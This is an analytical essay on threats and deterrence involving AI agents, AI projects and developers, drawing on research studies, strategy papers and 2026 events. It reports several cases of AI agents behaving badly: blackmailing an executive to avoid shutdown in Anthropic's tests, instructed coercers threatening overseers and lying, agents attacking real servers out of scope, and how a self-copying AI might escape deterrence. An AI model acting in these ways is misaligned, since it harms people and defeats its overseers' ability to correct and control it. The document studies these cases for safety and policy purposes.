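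In the meeting negotiations, coercers got the time they wanted in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent at baseline. But 44.7 per cent of the negotiations ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. This happened mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise, and the coercer held out for its first choice. The coercion runs allowed fewer turns than the baseline, so some might have reached agreement if they had run longer.

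### How the overseers treated threats

Models that made more threats did not get more approvals. In the three approval tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats and got its request approved 18 per cent of the time. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its runs and got approval no more often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in every run and got approval less often.

Smith and colleagues found 71 sentences in the overseers' approval messages that mentioned a threat or its cost, but none gave it as a reason for approving. The coercers had nearly always argued their case as well as making threats, and 42 per cent of the coercion runs contained a false claim. The overseers may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have used them to give in without admitting it, as governments sometimes do. Their messages can't settle this, because an overseer that had given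 in to a threat would have reason to hide it.

Overseers were more direct when they rejected a request after a threat. They identified the coercion in 80 per cent of these rejections, and in 77 per cent they said it had no bearing on the decision, even when refusing might harm the named person. They never rejected a request because of the coercion, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13 per cent of its rejections that approving under pressure would itself be a failure.

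Most of these overseers seem to have judged the request as if nobody had threatened them. This differs from the policy Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, under which an agent refuses threats because it expects its policy to discourage blackmailers. A target that doesn't care about the threatened consequence has a critical risk of 1, so even certain punishment gives it no reason to comply.

The coercers in this study were instructed to coerce, so the results don't show how often agents would do so unprompted. Smith and colleagues also point out that a well-designed system would not let an agent punish its own overseer. Overseers that ignored threats were still vulnerable to lies.

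### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, reports tests of sixteen models from several developers, none of which were told to threaten anyone. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email for an invented firm learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to wipe the model at five o'clock that afternoon. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs.

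One message from Claude had every part of a coercive threat. Claude demanded that the executive cancel the wipe, threatened to send details of his affair to his wife and the company's board if he went ahead, and promised to keep the affair confidential if he cancelled. The threat was believable because Claude had the evidence and could email anyone.

The executive might still have doubted that the model would carry out its threat. Once he had refused, exposing him would help the model only if doing so stopped the wipe, and the model would have to act before five o'clock. He also had little assurance that complying would protect him, because the model would still have the emails the next day. The researchers scored the message itself, so the results don't show whether a model would have exposed the affair after a refusal.

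The researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the wipe, so the rates do not estimate how often deployed models blackmail people. Some models also wrote that the scenario might be a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated.

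In the study by Smith and colleagues, later Claude models almost never made threats, even when instructed to. But those models weren't facing shutdown, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow written rules that included avoiding harm and being honest, then ran Anthropic's evaluation on them. Two versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Teaching a model a rule against harm therefore doesn't reliably stop this behaviour, at least in a small model.

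Evidence from outside such tests is much thinner. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it knew of no similar blackmail in real use. Khursheed and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026 in which agents did real harm outside a test. OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. As Khursheed and colleagues describe them, neither incident involved a demand, so both were cases of brute force rather than conditional threats.

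### Whether an AI agent can be deterred

Schelling remarked that threatening damage is no use against an unmanned vehicle. Its owner may value it and can be deterred from sending it, but once it is on its way, there is nobody inside to frighten. An AI agent that pursues its own goals is a harder case because it can read a threat and may respond to it.

Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to have the same incentives to avoid punishment. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may have little effect. They conclude that it "cannot be coerced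 by the promise of retaliation".

This argument claims both that the AI has nothing it fears losing and that nobody could reach it. The first claim is hard to square with Generous and colleagues' description of the AI as self-preserving, because an agent that tries to survive has at least its survival to lose. The second claim is more convincing. Suppose that an agent would gain 1 by defying a threat and lose 50 if all its copies were shut down. Its critical risk would be 1/51, so a 2 per cent chance of losing every copy would deter it. If it had fifty equally valuable copies and its opponents could reach only one, it would lose just 1, and its critical risk would rise to one half.

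An agent still under its developer's control is much easier to threaten, because the developer can shut it down, retrain it or take away its tools. Smith and colleagues point out that threats can affect AI agents even if they feel no pain, because they may depend on tools, on completing their tasks or on scoring well. An agent that wants to finish a task has reason to avoid being shut down, and one that cares about its present goals has reason to avoid retraining that would change them. A developer could also promise benefits, such as continued operation, and withdraw them if the agent misbehaved.

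The developer's threat may also be easy to believe, because a developer that discovered sabotage would usually want to shut the agent down anyway. Schelling would call this a warning rather than a threat. But if the agent were very profitable, the developer might be tempted to overlook the sabotage.

The agent must also take the threat seriously. One that believes it is in a simulation may ignore it, because neither the harm nor the punishment seems real. This could be a practical problem, since the Claude model attacked real targets while arguing that they were simulated. Punishment also can't deter an agent that expects nobody to identify it, and Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make the origin of cyberattacks and biological weapons very hard to trace.

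Assurance may be the hardest condition to meet, because developers routinely replace their models. By Myerson's argument, a shutdown threat deters an agent only to the extent that breaking the rules makes shutdown more likely. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway therefore has little reason to obey.

The executive in Anthropic's test posed an extreme form of this problem because he planned to wipe the model whatever it did, so it could not save itself by behaving well. If he had said he would keep it running as long as it followed the rules, it would have had something to gain by complying. The test therefore shows that some models act as if a shutdown matters to them, at least in a story, but not that a conditional threat of shutdown would have deterred them.

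The overseers that ignored threats suggest the opposite, but they were given a task that didn't depend on avoiding the threatened consequences. So an agent's response may depend as much on what it is instructed to value as on the underlying model. A direct test would be to give an agent something to lose, separately vary the chance of punishment after defiance and after compliance, and check whether the agent starts to comply when the difference is large enough.

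### Why denial needs fewer assumptions

A developer can also make misbehaviour unlikely to succeed, for example by isolating an agent from the internet or requiring a person to approve its most dangerous actions. This may deter the agent by denial. If the agent tries anyway and the barrier holds, the developer has defended itself without influencing the agent.

| Does the agent have to… | Deterrence by punishment | Deterrence by denial | Defence |
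|---|---|---|---|
| know about the measure? | Yes | Yes | No |
| lose something by trying and failing? | Yes | Yes, if only time or effort | No |
| expect to be spared if it complies? | Yes | No | No |

A barrier works the same way against an agent that feels no fear, thinks it is in a simulation or expects to be replaced next week, but it may not deter such an agent from trying. If failure would have no bad consequences for the agent, even a 1 per cent chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. An agent that could make a hundred independent attempts at those odds would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs to notice failed attempts and stop the agent from repeating them.

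Denial works only if the barrier is strong enough. A sufficiently capable agent might find a way around it, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can reach systems they were never supposed to touch. A threat of punishment doesn't depend on stopping the first attempt, so it may still deter an agent that could get through, provided that someone could find and punish it afterwards.

An agent can't respond to a threat of punishment unless it knows about it, but a barrier or a monitor may work better if the agent doesn't know the details. Generous and colleagues object that developers train AI systems on the methods used to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to handing an adversary one's war plans. They recommend four measures that don't require the AI to be afraid of anything: tighter secrecy, closer monitoring, studies of rogue AI on machines cut off from other networks,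 and teams prepared to respond if an AI escapes human control.

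## Threats against AI projects and their developers, 2025 to 2026

The states and companies that build AI have money, buildings and reputations to lose, so they are easier to threaten than the systems they build. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rival powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

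### Who threatens whom

The threat concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals could no longer resist it. If the state lost control of the system, it could endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to disable the project before they know which one they face.

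The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year, and a small lead could become an overwhelming one.

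The main parties are the United States and China, and each is both coercer and target. Their possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open sabotage, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project before completion has little reason to begin, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation. In their view, no treaty is necessary as long as each side recognises its own vulnerability.

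To maintain the standoff, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would respond to particular actions and agree not to fortify their datacentres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help states avoid attacking ordinary AI services by mistake. The standoff is meant to be temporary, giving states time and a motive to develop better ways of checking on each other.

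### Denial, with punishment in reserve

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, treats sabotage of an AI project as deterrence by denial. Attacks on other assets, at the top of the escalation ladder, would be deterrence by punishment.

Denial makes the threat easier to believe, because a state that fears for its survival would still want to stop the project after its threat had failed. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore describe MAIM as pre-emption. They think it is a mistake to fault it for lacking the assured retaliation that MAD depends on.

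However, a threat of pure denial gives the target little to fear. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, objected that a state loses much the same thing whether it halts its own programme or has it sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth either 100 or 1,000 if it succeeds, while not starting it is worth 0.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Value of starting if success is worth 100 | Value of starting if success is worth 1,000 |
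|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 490 |
| 80% | 10 | 190 |
| 90% | 0 | 90 |
| 95% | −5 | 40 |
| 99% | −9 | 0 |

With a prize of 100, sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter the project by itself. With a prize of 1,000, it has to work more than 99 per cent of the time. If it works half the time, the coercer must add a certain punishment of more than 40 in the first case and more than 490 in the second. (A government that feared losing control of its own AI would value success less, and would be easier to deter.)

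Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals reserved their most severe responses for the riskiest methods, such a state would have a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protecting its project, and its refusal to allow inspections would reveal its intentions. The first effect is still deterrence, but it deters the use of risky methods rather than the project itself. The other two could slow the state or expose it without changing its mind.

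### A line that research may cross gradually

MIRI's checklist for deterrence has seven conditions. Three concern the red line, which is the act that triggers the response. The target must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the coercer must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The other four are that the coercer is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the threatened penalty exceeds the target's expected gain, and that the target responds to incentives.

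Hendrycks and his co-authors give an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, answer that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI research can become automated gradually. China would then face the kind of salami tactics that worried Western governments in Berlin. MIRI adds that developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and can make a model much more capable after it is finished. A company might therefore cross the line without planning to.

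Another critic, David Abecassis, suggested that the line may also come too late, because a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks and leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the process at months to years.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how much destruction that would take. But the uncertainty in this example is about how much damage is too much, and everybody would notice a power outage. Two governments might disagree about whether a recursion had begun at all, and a government that can't tell where the line is will find it hard to stay behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence)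 would be too vague a trigger, and they want rivals to clarify their lines through continuing talks.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacentres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but enforcing such a line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Seeing what the rival is doing

A state that wants to respond to a rival's progress has to be able to observe it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to doubt that it could:

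- Chips and datacentres are easier to count than new algorithms, which may matter just as much. American officials professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies or inspectors to report it.
- Development is spread over many laboratories and sites.
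- Spying can cause a crisis itself, particularly if the same agents could steal the technology they are monitoring.

A state may be dominated by its rival if it misses a breakthrough, or start a needless conflict if it sees one where there is none. Suppose that a rival is close to a dangerous advance in one year out of twenty, and that an intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 per cent of those years and in 10 per cent of the others. About two alarms in three would then be false. Arnold fears that each side, expecting the other to strike on poor evidence, would want to strike first.

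Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states would spy on each other and consider attacks even if nobody had proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and that its inspections and agreed escalation ladders might make blunders less likely. This is a fair argument for inspections, but it doesn't show that a threat would deter a rival while visibility remains poor.

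States may need to make a threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the danger of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI points out that this is circular, since a state without inspections may not know when to carry out the threat meant to obtain them. It could threaten something easier to identify, such as a rival's other industries, but that would be punishment, which would bring back the problem of credibility.

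### Whether sabotage would stop a project or delay it

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers can restart their work from an earlier version, and much of their equipment would probably survive an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, participants playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that these exercises are a limited sample.

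A delay may still be enough. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be one of MAIM's proposers argues that the danger comes from the gap between the two states' capabilities. A state six months behind could catch up by delaying its rival for a year, and the rival would lose its prospect of a monopoly. But if each side delays the other equally, the gap stays the same.

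Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to work only for a time. Algorithms and chips would keep improving because that progress doesn't depend on any one datacentre, and eventually a state might not need a large datacentre to pass the current frontier. Developers may also learn to protect their projects against hacking and infiltration, which would leave a rival to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and hope that states will replace it with a more verifiable arrangement within some years. Deterrence would therefore have to last until states develop and accept ways to check on each other.

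### When the sabotage can itself be deterred

Wildeford and Delaney question the credibility of such threats mainly because the target could retaliate. In 2018 the American government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 per cent chance that an American project will lead to domination, which would be a loss of 100 for China. Sabotage that works 60 per cent of the time would cut the expected loss from 30 to 12. If American retaliation would be a loss of 1,000, China should hold back when it thinks retaliation is more than 1.8 per cent likely. The sabotage is worth carrying out for its own sake only if the target would probably tolerate it. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring domination,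 because rivals might steal the model or keep nuclear forces that survive an attack. A government that shares these doubts has less reason to risk retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change once governments understand what superintelligence could do. Governments may then see a bid for it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Secrecy would reduce the risk of retaliation, but if a project fails for no visible reason, its owners may blame bad luck and try again. A state that wants to deter another attempt has to let them suspect sabotage, which raises the risk of retaliation.

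The United States could also try to commit itself first, by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage while protecting and hiding its projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe this policy and call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. If China had meanwhile committed itself to sabotage, both countries would have lost a commitment race of the kind Kokotajlo described. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a simpler failure: MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. The threat will not deter a government that has never taken it seriously, just as the unannounced doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* failed to deter an attack.

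### Assurance between AI powers

A state that gives up a bid for dominance needs to believe that its rivals will leave its other AI projects alone. If spies are so unreliable that rivals often attack innocent projects, the state gains little by holding back, and by Myerson's argument the threat becomes much less effective. Better inspections would therefore make compliance safer and the threat more effective.

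The state also needs to believe that its rivals won't race while it holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on this by comparing the usual case for racing with their own view.

| Outcome | Payoff to a state in the case for racing | Payoff in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
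| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The second column has lower payoffs for racing because haste increases the risk of catastrophe and the winner may not achieve domination. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, and even a small risk of sabotage would make it prefer restraint. But it should still race if it expects the rival to race. Threats alone therefore don't remove the need for trust, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer enforceable international agreements. They think deterrence deserves study as a way to gain time, though they can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

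Any such agreement also faces Fearon's problem of preventive war, because one state may pull ahead anyway and then no longer have to keep the deal. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that rivals can't trust a state with sole control of superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider several kinds of costly signal that the United States could use to earn more trust.

Spending money on reassurance doesn't work alone, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack and would willingly spend the same amount while it waits. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so benefits the country. By then, foreign governments may have lost the power to punish anyone. The leaders who made the promise may also have left office,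 or changed their minds as domination came within reach.

A deposit is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This is the forfeit from Schelling's bargaining essay, used to support an assurance instead of a threat. But the gains from domination might exceed any deposit the United States would agree to make. Advanced AI might also make the United States so rich that the chips no longer mattered, or so powerful that it could take them back.

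Patell and Guest also consider making domination technically impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, or weapons that work only in defence. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret systems without the restriction. More modest steps include writing respect for sovereignty into the published rules for AI models and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest expect each of these to be weak on its own.

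Weak assurances may be enough if the rival is already uncertain. Suppose that a preventive war would cause the rival a loss of 30, and that domination, which the war would prevent, would cause a loss of 100. The rival attacks if it thinks domination is more than 30 per cent likely. It sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would obtain it if so, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The product is 32 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American assurances reduce the last figure to 70 per cent, the product falls to 28 per cent and the rival waits. A rival that was sure of American superiority and hostility would need much stronger assurances, and Patell and Guest doubt that the measures they describe could fully reassure it.

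### Fines for developers

Governments can also threaten the companies that build AI, and most such threats are written into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the AI Act, the higher amount applies.

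A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most €300 million. If ignoring a rule would save it €30 million, its critical risk is 10 per cent. If ignoring the rule would give it a lead worth €1 billion, even a certain fine would not deter it, although losing the European market might.

This threat avoids some of the difficulties of MAIM. The law sets out the duties in advance, so a company can reasonably expect compliance to protect it. Fining a company does the Commission very little harm, and other developers are watching, so the Commission has the same reason as the chain store to follow through. Restricting a model would be harder if European businesses had come to depend on it.

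The Commission took its first formal step in late August, when its AI Office sent information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides these into two groups. One concerned safety and security and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) stresses that a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

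The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider under these powers by early December 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dated 2 December, still treated the August requests as the start of enforcement. A separate ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect the same day, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

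The absence of fines might mean that the threat is working, but companies might also be complying for other reasons or breaking rules without anyone noticing. Four months is also a short time in which to expect fines. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation into the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in November 2024 and fined it twenty months later, in July 2026.

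More than 30 companies had still not published training summaries. The duty to publish one had applied to new models since August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines, though older models had longer to comply. For at least some of these companies, then, the law without enforcement may not have been much of a threat. If they publish now, after a formal request that mentions fines, that will be better evidence of deterrence than the absence of fines, especially if similar companies that received no request do not publish.

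### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

The US Defense Department started using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. Their dispute began that September, when the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department replied that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it has bought.

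On 27 February 2026, after the negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that governments had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that this endangered a contract worth up to $200 million as well as Anthropic's business with companies that work for the military.

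By then the pressure had failed to make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, and the department had begun removing a model it had wanted to use more freely. The department could still defend the exclusion as a way to protect itself or as a lesson to other suppliers, and the courts have disagreed about which it was.

The department had based the designation on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of them, calling it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block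 military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends on what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it".

If the department distrusted Claude, dropping it was in the department's own interest, and announcing the decision beforehand would have been a warning in Schelling's sense. Judge Lin, however, described a punishment. She wrote in her August decision that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In her account, the government acted like the chain store that starts a price war to deter later competitors. The government could have had both motives. The appeals judges said they did not dispute her conclusions.

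Anthropic may have refused because it valued the two restrictions more than the contract. It may also have expected the courts to limit the damage. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, a month after the government announced them. A target that can sue has less to fear from a government's threat. Complying also raised a question of assurance, since a company that accepts "all lawful uses" has no contractual protection if the law later permits something it objects to.

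By late November neither side had clearly won. The appeals ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The department gained that power but not the terms it originally wanted. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

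The largest effect may be on other companies. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If so, a threat that failed against Anthropic could still succeed against its competitors, who might drop their own restrictions without a public dispute to study.
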